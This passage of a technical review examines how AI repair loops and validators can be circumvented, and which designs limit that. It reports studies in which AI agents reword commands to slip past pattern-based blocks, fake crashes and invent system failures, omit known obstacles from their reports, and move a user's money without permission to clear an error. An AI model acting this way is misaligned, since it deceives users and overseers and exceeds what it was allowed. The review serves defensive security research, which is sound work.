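3. Before allowing a call, it searches the graph for a path leading from an earlier denial. If it finds one, it blocks the call.

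The program cannot detect whether the model used what it learned from the denial, so the link is a guess based on timing. This is a serious problem for a repair loop because the call after a denial is usually the corrected version. Read literally, the published algorithm would block that call too. That block would count as another denial, so the algorithm would also block the next call, and the loop could never recover. Chinaei acknowledges that the method may block harmless calls and suggests refinements such as an adjustable time window, but has not measured how often this happens. The method can also miss a leak that occurs several calls after the denial.

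The evidence that the defence works is limited to three scenarios that Chinaei built by hand, and only the password-file scenario involves a denial. The other two test whether the program can trace untrusted text through a formatting tool and recognise an untrusted email address inside a contact record. The program blocked all three attacks, while a simpler check of the assistant's history blocked none. But Chinaei designed each scenario around a feature that the simpler check lacked, and ran no large-scale tests with leading models. The scenarios show how such a leak could happen but don't measure how often assistants would be fooled.

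A simpler precaution is to give the same reply whether or not the protected record exists. The hotel's assistant could always say that it does not give out information about guests. But an honest caller who has misspelled a name will not learn of the mistake.

Using the same wording for every refusal does not protect a secret if the decision to refuse depends on that secret. In the earlier example, a refusal revealed three people's salaries for this reason. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) is the source of the remedy given there, which is to base the decision only on what the user already knows.

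### Should the model see the reason?

Developers can hide a rejection message from the user and still show it to the model. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) argues that the model should not see the reason either. In this system, a model plans the tool calls and a separate program vets and runs them. The program checks which tools the task may use, how much authority the person or process that started the task has granted, how much harm the call could do, and whether an outside authority approves the use of that resource. If the program blocks a call, the model sees the same generic failure as when a tool breaks.

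Guerin and Guerin reason that a model told which rule blocked a command can reword the command or switch tools until something passes. A model that sees only a failure has much less information to guide its next attempt, which is consistent with the earlier limit on how much a set of replies can reveal.

Hiding the reason does not stop the model from trying again, however. When a step fails in KAIJU, a model proposes a replacement, which may use different parameters or another tool. A blocked step looks the same as a broken one, so a security rejection starts the same search for alternatives. KAIJU judges how harmful a shell command is partly by matching text patterns. If it blocks a command that would delete a file, the model might try another that would delete the same file but does not match the pattern. The model could then get around the policy without knowing that there was a rule.

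The system also cannot ask the user for help while running a plan, so it must find another method or report that it could not finish. Some rejections can be fixed only with the user's approval, and the message "failed" alone would not indicate that approval is needed.

Guerin and Guerin measured speed and completion on 40 queries and accuracy on 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. None of these tests included an attack, so they did not measure whether hiding the reasons improves security. FORK's comparison of untrained validators provides some indirect evidence that it does, since attacks succeeded less often with fixed refusals than with explanations. But 30.3% of the attacks still succeeded when the attacker could learn from the message only that the validator had rejected the call.

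## Can a repair loop weaken security when nobody is attacking?

In the tests of rejection messages, someone wanted the forbidden output. A repair loop can also go wrong without an attacker, because a model can get its output past a check without fixing the problem the check was meant to catch. In experiments with code, the main harms so far have been broken programs and scan results that make the code look more secure than it is. There is less evidence that repair makes code more vulnerable. The risk is probably higher when the validator accepts a claim from the model without verifying it, or when no truthful answer can pass.

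### Code repaired against a security scanner

A security scanner reads source code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate a weakness. One common rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs a piece of text as code. Scanners are fast and use little compute, so they are an obvious choice of validator for a repair loop.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit. They used two models from the Qwen2.5 family and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They ran the models on three sets of Python tasks, which differ in how well the scanners' alerts match real problems. They measured security without relying on the scanners.

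| Task set | Tasks | How the scanners behave | Independent measure of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Rarely flag the solutions | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 | Most often flag something the task requires | Real attacks on the running program |
| RiskyPy | 73 | Flag most solutions | A language model acting as judge |

One of the compared methods, FDSP, is a conventional repair loop. The model writes a program, Bandit scans it, and the model proposes and applies fixes until Bandit reports nothing or five rounds have passed. Another method, Steering, interrupts the model while it is writing. It runs Semgrep after each line and, if Semgrep raises an alert, deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue.

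Many of the alerts on RiskyPy were false alarms. The judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure, depending on the model. These figures are approximate, because two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs. On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed most of the insecure programs. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of those. A loop that stops when the scanner finds nothing would release nearly all of these insecure programs on the first try.

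The next table shows what FDSP did on RiskyPy. Each cell gives the share of tasks without the loop and then with it.

| Model | Working, with no alerts | Working and judged secure | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 53.9% | 52.5% → 66.2% | 96.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 47.0% | 34.7% → 30.6% | 82.6% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 45.2% | 31.5% → 27.4% | 72.6% → 52.1% |

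By the judge's count, the loop increased the number of good programs only for DeepSeek. A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that the number had more than doubled for every model.

The pattern held across the scanner-guided methods. Lunghi and colleagues tested four methods on RiskyPy with three models each. All 12 comparisons showed a significant rise in working programs without alerts, but only 2 showed a significant rise in working programs that the judge considered secure. Both used DeepSeek, one with FDSP and the other with Steering. DeepSeek also reached 63.5% when it criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, so much of its gain probably came from reviewing the code again.

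In the other ten comparisons, the code did not necessarily become less secure. With FDSP, the share of programs judged secure, whether or not they worked, rose for all three models. The repairs instead broke programs, and how often they did so depended on how much rewriting an alert called for. Removing `eval` from a calculator, for example, means rewriting the code that computes the answer. After an `eval` alert, Steering led DeepSeek to a secure, working program in 21 of 33 cases and broke no programs. With Qwen2.5-72B, it succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 programs.

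The alert disappeared but the program was still insecure in 8.6% to 12.1% of the RiskyPy cases in which an alert had interrupted Steering. The remaining weakness may have had nothing to do with the alert, so these cases don't necessarily show the model hiding a flaw from the scanner.

### An alert that contradicts the task

Each BaxBench program is a web server that runs in a container, an isolated environment on the host machine. The tests connect from outside the container, so the task requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from other machines. Semgrep flags that address because it can expose a server unintentionally. The usual fix is to switch to an address that only the same machine can reach, which clears the alert but also cuts the server off from its users.

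Steering's prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the alert appeared and the original program had worked.

Steering intervenes before the program is finished, so those 79 cases did not come from an ordinary repair loop. But FDSP, which repairs finished programs, had the same problem. With DeepSeek, it cut the share of working servers from 65.9% to 2.4%. It also cut the share that an attacker could exploit from 32.1% to zero, mostly because the attacks could no longer connect. A security report that counted only successful attacks would have shown a perfect result, even though almost none of the servers worked.

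The models sometimes kept code that Semgrep had flagged by mistake. Some RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches whatever web address the user supplies, which Semgrep also flags, and DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that contradict the task before the model receives them, because an instruction to ignore them was not enough. They also suggest letting the model dispute an alert by explaining why the task needs the flagged code.

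### Loops that made code more secure

Repair loops do much better when the check closely matches the flaw. *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) used three versions of a course-management website, written in Python, JavaScript and PHP. All the functional tests passed at the start, but 26 security tests failed. These tests send requests that the site should refuse, such as an attempt to read another course's data, and check what happens.

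ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each tried to fix all 26 failures, for 52 attempted repairs in total. Each model received the failing test and the relevant code, diagnosed the problem and wrote a patch. The program then ran the security test again, along with the full set of functional tests.

One attempt fixed 16 of the 52. A second raised the total to 40 but broke three functional tests that had passed before. ChatGPT-5 fixed none of the seven Python failures on the first attempt and four by the second. The second attempt could include extra files as well as the test result, so the feedback alone may not explain the improvement. The models had also seen the test that decided whether a repair counted. The earlier patches that left an access boundary open showed that passing a known test does not rule out another route to the same data.

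*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary repair loop with a system that warns the model earlier. Reasoning models usually draft their code while working through a problem, before giving a final answer. SecReason scans that draft, pauses the model when a rule matches, inserts a warning and lets the model continue. The ordinary loop waits for the final answer, then returns the same warning and asks for a new version, up to twice.

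Han and colleagues ran both on tasks for which the model had produced working but insecure code at least once in five unassisted tries. The starting rates of secure code are low because of this selection. The table gives the percentage of runs, first without a loop and then with the ordinary one.

| Model and benchmark | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, CWEval | 14.4 → 84.6 | 79.0 → 1.5 | 6.7 → 13.8 |
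| Qwen3.6-35B, SecCodeBench | 10.8 → 67.2 | 80.0 → 4.6 | 9.2 → 28.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B, CWEval | 4.5 → 96.1 | 92.3 → 0.6 | 3.2 → 3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B, SecCodeBench | 8.6 → 77.3 | 89.1 → 0.9 | 2.3 → 21.8 |

SecReason produced working, secure programs two to six percentage points more often than the ordinary loop in all four rows, and it used fewer tokens. It also broke some programs. Of the 110 SecReason runs that ended without a working program, 58 called library functions incorrectly or called ones that did not exist in the installed version. Another 31 compiled but had faults in the new security code, such as a check so strict that it rejected legitimate input.

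These results depend on unusually accurate rules. Han and colleagues had a model write the rules using insecure code from the same tasks, and the rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs. Rules written from half of the tasks caught only 7% of the insecure programs from the other half. With Semgrep's official rules, SecReason raised the share of runs that produced secure, working code from 12.6% with no help to 27.7% for Qwen, and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. In most of the runs that ended insecure, no rule matched, so the model got no warning.

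Leaving out the check did not make the code safer. When Han and colleagues instead told the models that the code had strict security requirements and asked them to review their drafts, 18.5% to 29.7% of runs still ended in working but insecure code. In 72% of those runs, the model had identified the weakness in its reasoning but either treated the fix as someone else's job or fixed it only partly.

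### How models respond to false alarms

Han and colleagues also tested the effect of deliberate false alarms on 15 tasks for which the models already wrote secure code. In one version, a rule flagged something that every correct solution needs, such as calls to a hashing library in a hashing task. With the ordinary loop, the share of programs that did not work rose from 5.3% to 14.7% for Qwen and from zero to 10.7% for Gemma. With SecReason, the share stayed at 2.7% for Qwen and rose from 1.3% to 5.3% for Gemma. Almost none of the programs became insecure.

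The models responded differently to the same warning under the two methods. When it came as a new request after the final answer, they accepted it in 75% of the rounds examined and tried to remove harmless code. When SecReason inserted it into their reasoning, they explicitly rejected it as mistaken in 45% of the runs examined.

This may help explain why Lunghi and colleagues found that models so often obeyed alerts under Steering, which also interrupts the model early but puts the alert in the user's message. A model may be more likely to obey an alert that appears to come from the user than one that appears in its own reasoning. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

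### Repeated requests for improvement

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, an earlier study by Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), is sometimes relevant to this question but tested something else. The researchers took ten pieces of secure code in C and Java and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, starting each time from its latest version. They did this with four kinds of request, producing 400 code samples over 40 rounds.

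Samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed or lower memory use to 124, and general requests to "improve" the code to 67. Even requests for better security led to 38. In one series of general requests, the second revision simplified a database query by removing the protection against injected commands. In another series, a request for speed led the model to drop the check that kept data within its allotted memory.

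In this study, GPT-4o had to produce a new version even when the code needed no change. The results show that repeated rewriting can make secure code less secure, which is a reason to stop a loop once an output passes and to reject revisions that add violations. The loop had no validator, so the study does not show that feedback from a check makes code less secure.

Results with newer models are more encouraging, although none of these studies repeats the experiment. In the closest test, Lunghi and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own code. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of RiskyPy programs judged secure rose from 54.3% to 72.6%, while the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 89.5%. On a second attempt, ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 fixed far more security failures than the number of functions they broke. Those loops were much shorter than ten rounds, so they don't show whether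 newer models would also do damage if nobody told them to stop.

### A safety flag that must be true

The checks so far have examined the code itself, but some validators check what the model claims to have done. Suppose the hotel's delivery form has a field called `guest_consented`, and the validator rejects any record in which it is false. The assistant can clear the error by changing `false` to `true`, without anyone asking the guest.

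*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) describes a validator with this kind of rule. Three small models read 320 invented medical cases and filled in structured records with fields such as diagnosis code, medication and dose. When a record failed, a repair loop returned the name of each faulty field and the rule it had broken, and the model had up to three attempts to repair the record. The share of valid records rose from 89.0% to 99.0%.

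Most of the failures were ordinary errors. For example, a model might write "BD", an international abbreviation for twice a day, when the schema required the American "BID". But the records also contained safety flags for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening. The schema allowed only "true" for each flag, so "false" was the same type of error as "BD".

Whether this matters depends on what the flags mean, which Shen does not define precisely. If "true" is an instruction for another system to run the checks, requiring it is sensible, and changing "false" to "true" makes the record safer. If "true" means someone has already checked the patient's allergies, the loop prompts the model to change a statement about the past. The pipeline Shen describes has no step that looks up allergies or interactions, so under this second reading a "true" on the first try would be no better supported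 than one after a repair.

Shen does not report how often a model changed a flag, so the study does not establish that this happened. The design makes it possible, though, because a repair counts as a success if it produces a valid record, even if it changes the declaration and leaves the prescription unchanged. Shen points out that a valid record may still be clinically wrong.

In one failure that the loop could not fix, a model gave a dose in mg/kg/hour (milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour). The schema accepted only simple units such as mg, so the record kept failing. It would have passed if the model had changed the unit to "mg" and kept the number, but it would then have described a different dose. Shen proposes sending such cases to a person, which is safer than continuing to ask the model for a valid answer. Similarly, the system that performs the allergy check could set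 the allergy flag itself, just as LeanGuard accepts a customer's confirmation only from a separate screen.

### When no honest answer passes

A model may also face rules that it cannot satisfy truthfully. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) tested this situation with GPT-4o, an older model, acting as a bank's customer-service agent. A program controlled which steps the agent could take and blocked the one that would display a customer's bill, but the agent's instructions still required it to help. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

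The researchers then removed the agent's honest ways out level by level, from 0 to 8. At level 4, alerts discouraged the agent from revealing data. At level 5, they took away the billing data and added a check for stepping out of character, so the agent could not say it was just an AI. At level 6, they described the agent as unfamiliar with the bank's policies, so it could not cite one, and at level 7 they stopped it from taking back anything it had said.

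In 360 turns at levels 0 to 3, the model invented no system failures, but it revealed information from its prompt or the conversation 62 times. Those leaks may matter more for security than the failures it invented later.

From level 5, it made up technical problems. In one session it told the customer that a "hand-off" between the customer record system and the billing module was taking longer than expected, though its prompt mentioned only a loading screen. It made up problems like this in six of the eight sessions, which ran for 60 turns each, half at level 5 and half at level 7. The inventions began between turns 11 and 32 and affected 1 to 30 turns per session.

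In each of those sessions, the controlling program rejected between 17 and 46 of the agent's attempted steps. This resembles a repair loop, but the program checked only the steps, and nothing checked whether the agent's explanations were true. The two sessions without inventions had 29 and 31 rejections, so repeated rejection was not enough to cause inventions.

Rodríguez and colleagues also gave the model the correct billing figures partway through. The model used them if it had not yet invented an explanation, but ignored them once it had invented three or more. The researchers ran each condition once, so the result is only a reason to test whether late corrections fail in general.

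This study is a weak basis for generalising because it tested one model from one company, and the researchers deliberately closed the honest exits. The instructions were cumulative, and those from lower levels included permission to give plausible explanations and hints towards making up an obstacle. Level 7 also supplied fragments of error messages, which the model completed. Closing the exits clearly mattered, since the hints had no such effect while honest exits remained, but with this much prompting it would be an overstatement to call the inventions spontaneous. The customer was also applying pressure, though only to get a bill.

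One variation suggests a simple remedy. The researchers tried roles in five departments of the bank, and at level 5 only the compliance officer invented nothing. The role's formal style let the model say "I am not authorised to comment", which was true. A model in a repair loop would have the same option if the output format included a valid way to report "I could not do this".

The study began with an incident in an earlier test, when a user told a GPT-4o banking agent that its connection would "die" unless it gave up some information. The agent replied with what looked like a Python error, repeated it twice, then resumed normal service when the user offered a password. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the model had faked a crash. The text closely resembles a real error from Tenacity, the Python retry library, but its memory addresses contain the letter "w", which cannot appear in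 a hexadecimal number. That supports their conclusion, although the controlled sessions never reproduced a full fake crash.

Newer models can also leave out bad news. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the two models' system card, OpenAI's report on their safety testing. According to the card, both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out "known obstacles" when reporting their work. The word "known" suggests that the models were aware of what they left out.

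This finding concerns how the models report their work, not how they respond to a validator, and leaving out an obstacle is different from inventing one. It still matters when a loop ends with a report from the model, because if the model passed a check by skipping the part that kept failing, the developer may not find out unless it is in the report.

### Clearing an error by exceeding permission

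An ordinary error can also lead a model to break a security rule. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Pan, Jones and colleagues, describes an agent that tries to pay an invoice and gets an error because the account holds too little money. The agent then moves money from another of the user's accounts without permission, and the payment goes through.

They call this in-context reward hacking. The model pursues a goal over several rounds of feedback and causes harm that the goal does not account for, without any change to its weights. Their other main example is a model that makes social media posts more toxic as it rewrites them to attract more engagement.

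A separate team led by Jane Pan found a similar effect later that year in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One model revised essays using scores and comments from a second model. The scores kept rising, but human readers did not see a matching improvement in the essays. The setting was different, so this result does not replicate the invoice example.

More recently, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model could pass this test and still give a false account of why it failed the task.

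## Which loop designs limit circumvention, and what do they cost?

The strongest design enforces permissions outside the model, so that a forbidden output cannot take effect. If the database does not return another guest's record to this user, it hardly matters how many queries the model writes or how much the rejection messages reveal. But this design works only for rules that a developer can state exactly. For other rules, a developer can limit which failures lead to a retry, what a repair may edit and how many tries each person gets. All of these limits lower the risk, but most also prevent some legitimate tasks.

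### Sort failures before retrying

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) is a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules. It describes a program that sorts each failure into one of six kinds and responds accordingly. The examples in the table come from the hotel.

| Kind of failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | "March 3rd" | Ask again with the problem stated, up to a limit |
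| Unsupported statement | A fee that is not in the price list | Reject the statement and give the reason |
| Not allowed | Another guest's address | Refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn |
| Incomplete | No departure date | Treat the answer as unknown and work out what is missing |
| Failed call | The model does not answer in time | Stop |
| Plausible but wrong | A valid date that the guest did not ask for | No check of the reply alone can find this, so compare it with a source or ask a person |

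The model still receives the reason for a refusal and can propose another action. In one of Handschuh and colleagues' example programs, an admissions assistant may look up requirements and answer the applicant, but may not send an admission offer. The model has four steps in all. If it proposes an offer, a rule blocks it and returns the message "action not granted for this task". The reason does not help the model get around this rule, because the rule checks the proposed action against a list of two permitted ones. Handschuh and colleagues report only a demonstration run of this design, so its effect on security is unknown.

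"Not allowed" is also too broad a category for deciding whether to retry, as the LeanGuard tests showed. After a refusal, a program should ask for approval if that is what's missing, offer an authorised alternative if the policy has one, and otherwise stop.

Stopping at every security rejection would be simpler, but it is an inefficient way to prevent leaks. Suppose, using the hotel's earlier invented figures, that 10,000 guests ask about a scarf and 100 of them really want the address. As before, the validator misses 2% of the addresses.

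| Loop | Scarves sent to the front desk | Addresses leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first rejection | 6,930 | 61 |
| Allows three tries | 9,566 | 88 |

Stopping early prevents 27 leaks but also blocks 2,636 legitimate deliveries. Of the 61 remaining leaks, 59 happen on well-meaning guests' first tries, so limiting retries can't prevent them. A loop that suggests the front desk after the first rejection should do better than either of these, because it makes a permitted second try more likely.

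Some systems do not separate security rejections from other errors. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a commercial system that turns questions about financial data into database queries. FLINT allows one retry after a failed query, whether the cause was a syntax error or a permission violation. Without the retry, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.1% on questions about mergers and other deals, but only from 68.8% to 67.9% on questions about company finances. The failures often came from local mistakes, such as a misspelled column, so FLINT could probably stop on permission violations and keep nearly all of the accuracy gained from retrying. FLINT also enforces permissions in the database, so its retries are much less risky than those of a loop protected only by a validator.

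In *Carolina Guide*, Torkian and Zhou (2026) describe an assistant that answers students' questions about university policies. It refuses prohibited requests, such as those for personal data, before it looks anything up. A later check automatically corrects minor violations in the draft answer and rejects drafts with major ones. In a small test, the assistant refused 12 of 14 unsafe requests and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones.

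When the assistant refuses a question as out of scope, it also searches for related policies and offers reworded questions, which the student can submit with a click. These suggestions could lead a student to an authorised alternative. But Torkian and Zhou intend them for legitimate questions that happen to contain a forbidden term, so a suggestion may only remove that term. If the request is otherwise the same, the software has reworded a forbidden question for the student. Each click also starts a new request with its own set of tries.

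The suggestions would be safer if every check ran on the new question and each click on a suggestion counted as another try at the same goal. Torkian and Zhou did not test the suggestions, and their safety test used single questions without prompt injection.

### Release only what passes every check

A repair can fix the reported error and introduce another, so the program has to run every check again on the final version. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a loop that repairs database queries. A query placed one total inside another, which SQL does not allow. The model's rewrite fixed that but used a date function that the database lacks. Post-SQLFix checked the whole query again, found two new errors and rejected the rewrite. A loop that rechecked only the original error would have accepted it. Similarly, a model that corrects a date could add an address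 to the notes.

Post-SQLFix does not fail closed. When it runs out of tries, it returns the last query it accepted, even if that query still contains errors. This is reasonable for faulty SQL, which the database will often refuse to run anyway. But after a security rejection, the same rule could return a forbidden query that runs without error, which probably explains the last few violations in the column-permission tests.

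A loop also has to fail closed when a check breaks. Handschuh and colleagues describe a payment system in which fixed rules and a language model each recommend releasing, holding or blocking a transfer. The system follows the strictest recommendation and treats a missing or unreadable one as "hold". They found two prototypes at a programming competition that treated a failed check as a pass. One recorded "yes" when it could not reach the model meant to judge an output, and the other recorded "clean" when it could not parse the model's reply.

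Requiring every check to approve a payment causes more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly hold 3% of good payments, together they hold 8.7%. An outage of one check also stops every payment. Where that is unacceptable, Handschuh and colleagues suggest letting the fixed rules decide alone during the outage and recording that the model was unavailable. They advise against using this design at all where withholding an action is itself dangerous, as with an emergency call.

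### Count tries per person and per goal

Common libraries limit attempts per call or run, so a person can get more tries by opening new conversations. If each try had a 2% chance of causing a breach (an invented figure), three tries would carry a 5.9% risk. Twenty conversations with three tries each would raise the risk to 70%. Limiting the person to six tries at the same goal across all conversations would keep it to 11.4%.

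To apply such a limit, the program has to recognise attempts at the same goal even when the wording changes. It can keep a separate count of security rejections for each record the output would have revealed or rule it would have broken. It does not need to count ordinary errors, because rejecting a date format reveals nothing about the policy.

An attacker with several accounts can get around a limit on each one, so the program should also count rejections for each protected record across all accounts. A high count should lead to a stricter identity check rather than block access, because otherwise anyone could lock a guest out of their own booking by asking for it repeatedly. The hotel would also have to keep a log of who asked for which record, and that log is itself sensitive.

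A strict limit can catch honest users. Suppose the hotel suspends an account after three security rejections in a month, and an honest user has a 5% chance of one in each conversation. Someone who has 20 conversations a month has a 7.5% chance of being suspended. If five such people share an account, as front desk staff might, the chance is 88%. Counting rejections by goal makes suspension much less likely, because five people doing ordinary work will rarely trigger three rejections over the same record.

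These limits count only rejections, so stopping someone who works out a salary from two permitted averages takes something like Snowflake's privacy budget instead.

### Limit what a repair may change

A model that rewrites a whole output to fix one field can damage another. *ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write a patch, a short list of edits to a rejected tool call. The model gets at most two tries and can choose to stop. If any edit would touch a protected field, a program rejects the whole patch, and the attempt still counts as a try. Otherwise, the program applies the patch and runs the checks again. A call that fails the checks never runs.

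They compared four methods on 192 damaged tool calls, with five training runs per method. All four received the same information about the error. A repair counted as a success only if the resulting call did what the task required.

| Repair method | Successful repairs | Unintended edits per 100 calls | Tokens written per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole call | 91.5% | 18.8 | 137 |
| Rewrite it with constrained decoding | 88.8% | 17.4 | 146 |
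| Write a patch | 90.8% | 4.9 | 45 |
| Write a patch with protected fields and the option to stop | 93.6% | 1.7 | 34 |

Most of the reduction in unintended edits comes from using patches at all. Part of the last method's lead comes from additional training. In a separate comparison, that training raised its success rate from 91.9% to 93.8%.

In the scarf example, a patch that could change only the delivery field could not move the address into the notes. But ContractRL only encourages the model to edit near the reported error, so the developer would have to mark the notes as protected. ContractRL's success rate also fell from 95.0% for single-field faults to 79.4% when several fields were wrong or the error report was ambiguous, and to 64.6% on tasks with eight steps.

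Post-SQLFix applies a similar restriction to database queries. It accepts a repair only if all of these conditions hold:

- The query has fewer errors than before.
- No error that an earlier repair fixed has come back.
- The changes stay within the parts of the query that the repair needs to touch.
- Everything else in the query is still there.

Guo and colleagues give an example that shows why the last condition matters. A model was asked about the bank account behind order 33333, and its first query left out a table. The repair added the table but dropped the filter for that order, so the query would have run without error and returned data about every account. Post-SQLFix rejected it, and the next try kept the filter. If the filter had limited the results to the current guest's bookings, dropping it would have exposed other guests' bookings.

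In another case, a loop that relied on the database's error messages removed an error by deleting the average from the query, which then returned the separate monthly counts. If managers were allowed to see a salary column only as an average, a similar edit could reveal individual salaries.

These restrictions did not make the queries less useful. Post-SQLFix fixed 77.8% of the execution errors that loops based on database messages had left unfixed, using fewer than half as many rounds and 30% fewer tokens. It takes more work to develop, since each kind of repair needs a rule about what it may change. It also relies on the protected parts being right to begin with. If the model left the guest filter out of its first query, the program has no filter to preserve. Its rules cover SQL errors but not permissions, which need a separate check.

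Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, tested a progress rule on software that restyles web pages to make them easier to read and use. Under the rule, the software keeps a change only if the total number of accessibility violations falls and no new type of violation appears. Otherwise it restores the page and tries again, up to three times. In their earlier tests on live sites, unchecked changes by five small models improved the page in 24 of 100 trials and made it worse in 20.

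The loop rejected all 126 harmful changes in its test, three tries on each of 42 pages, and left every page unchanged. But a simple script wrote those changes, and it produced only kinds of harm that the checks measure. No language model or adaptive attacker took part. The result shows that the rule works as designed, but an attacker would look for harm that the checks do not measure, and the rule would let that through.

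Progress is also not enough for a security check. A query that exposes one hidden column is better than one that exposes two, but the policy still forbids it. A loop can use a progress rule to choose which draft to keep working on, as long as it releases only a draft with no violations.

### Enforce permissions outside the model

FLINT's queries run through a read-only connection, so they cannot change or delete anything. Because read-only queries can still expose private data, the database also limits which rows each user can see, and a gateway rejects queries that use tables or columns outside the user's permissions. Rewriting a rejected query does not give the model access to the data unless the permissions are wrong. The published tests measured FLINT's accuracy and speed but did not include attacks.

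Row and column permissions are not enough when an action is safe in one situation and harmful in another. An assistant may need to email a summary to someone outside the company, for example, but not after reading both a secret file and a document from an unknown sender. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a program called FORGE for rules of this kind. It works as follows:

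1. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result, and which earlier ones could have influenced each of them.
2. When the model proposes an action, FORGE holds it and collects the relevant facts, such as who the user is and whether the email could contain anything from the secret file.
3. It applies the developer's rules to those facts. Any rule that forbids the action overrides a rule that allows it.
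4. If the rules forbid the action, it never runs, and the model receives structured feedback about the denial.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through FORGE, the recorded facts are accurate, and the rules express what the developer meant. A language model can translate a written policy into rules, but it may omit a condition, so someone has to check the translation.

In a small test, a planted instruction told a GPT-4.1-mini assistant to send secret merger plans to an outside address. The assistant did so in all five trials when only its prompt forbade it, and in none with FORGE. The AgentDojo benchmark gives a better idea of the downsides. The prompts for all the assistants in this table also repeated the user's request, a simple defence against planted instructions.

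| Additional protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| A stricter policy on where data may go | About the same as with FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE stopped nearly all of the attacks, but the assistant completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than it would have without FORGE. AgentDojo's planted text does not change in response to denials. An attacker who adapted to denials would still fail at attacks that the rules forbid, but might find more of the attacks that the rules allow.

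With rules for customer service, FORGE raised average success across three leading models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks, probably because the assistant could correct a mistaken booking or refund before it took effect. The median decision took less than a millisecond, and median running times rose by less than 7%. The assistant cannot overrule FORGE, but some of the airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, so a customer who learns why the cancellation failed could give a different reason.

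FORGE's rules are the same for every task, whereas *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for each request. If a user asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy may require the assistant to list the user's transactions first, then allow a payment only to someone listed as a sender and only for the amount that person sent. The model that writes the policy is given the request and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so text planted in them cannot influence it. When Sapien blocks a call, it returns feedback with the denial so the assistant can correct itself.

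Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the assistant. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of permitted calls could carry it out. Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. A plain list of permitted tools blocked about half as many attacks on Toolathlon. Sapien reduced the share of tasks that assistants completed by at most a few percentage points.

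These figures are unusually relevant to repair loops because retrying cannot help with an attack that no permitted sequence can carry out. For each of the other attacks, the policy permits at least one sequence that works, and a persistent attacker might find it. Some of Sapien's conditions also depend on a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question, which could change between tries.

Sapien protects users from planted instructions, but it does not protect the hotel from harmful requests made by guests. It derives the policy from the user's request without judging whether that request is acceptable, so a guest who asks for someone else's booking would get a policy that allows the assistant to look for it. The hotel's own database permissions would have to block that search.

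### Stop or call a person after repeated denials

Handschuh and colleagues end a repair loop early if the same error message appears twice in a row. This saves attempts when a model is stuck, as LeanGuard's models were when they repeated a denied call. Its effect on security depends on how the messages are worded. The loop stops after two security rejections if they all have the same text, but if each message names a different fault, it continues until the attempt budget runs out, even though an attacker may be learning from every message. A program should therefore count security rejections rather than compare their wording.

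A person can resolve some cases that the loop cannot. In an example from Handschuh and colleagues, an assistant asks an applicant at most twice which degree they mean, then passes the conversation to an admissions officer. In another, a model assesses applications that the rules do not settle. The officer sees the assessment as a note, but it does not affect the outcome by itself.

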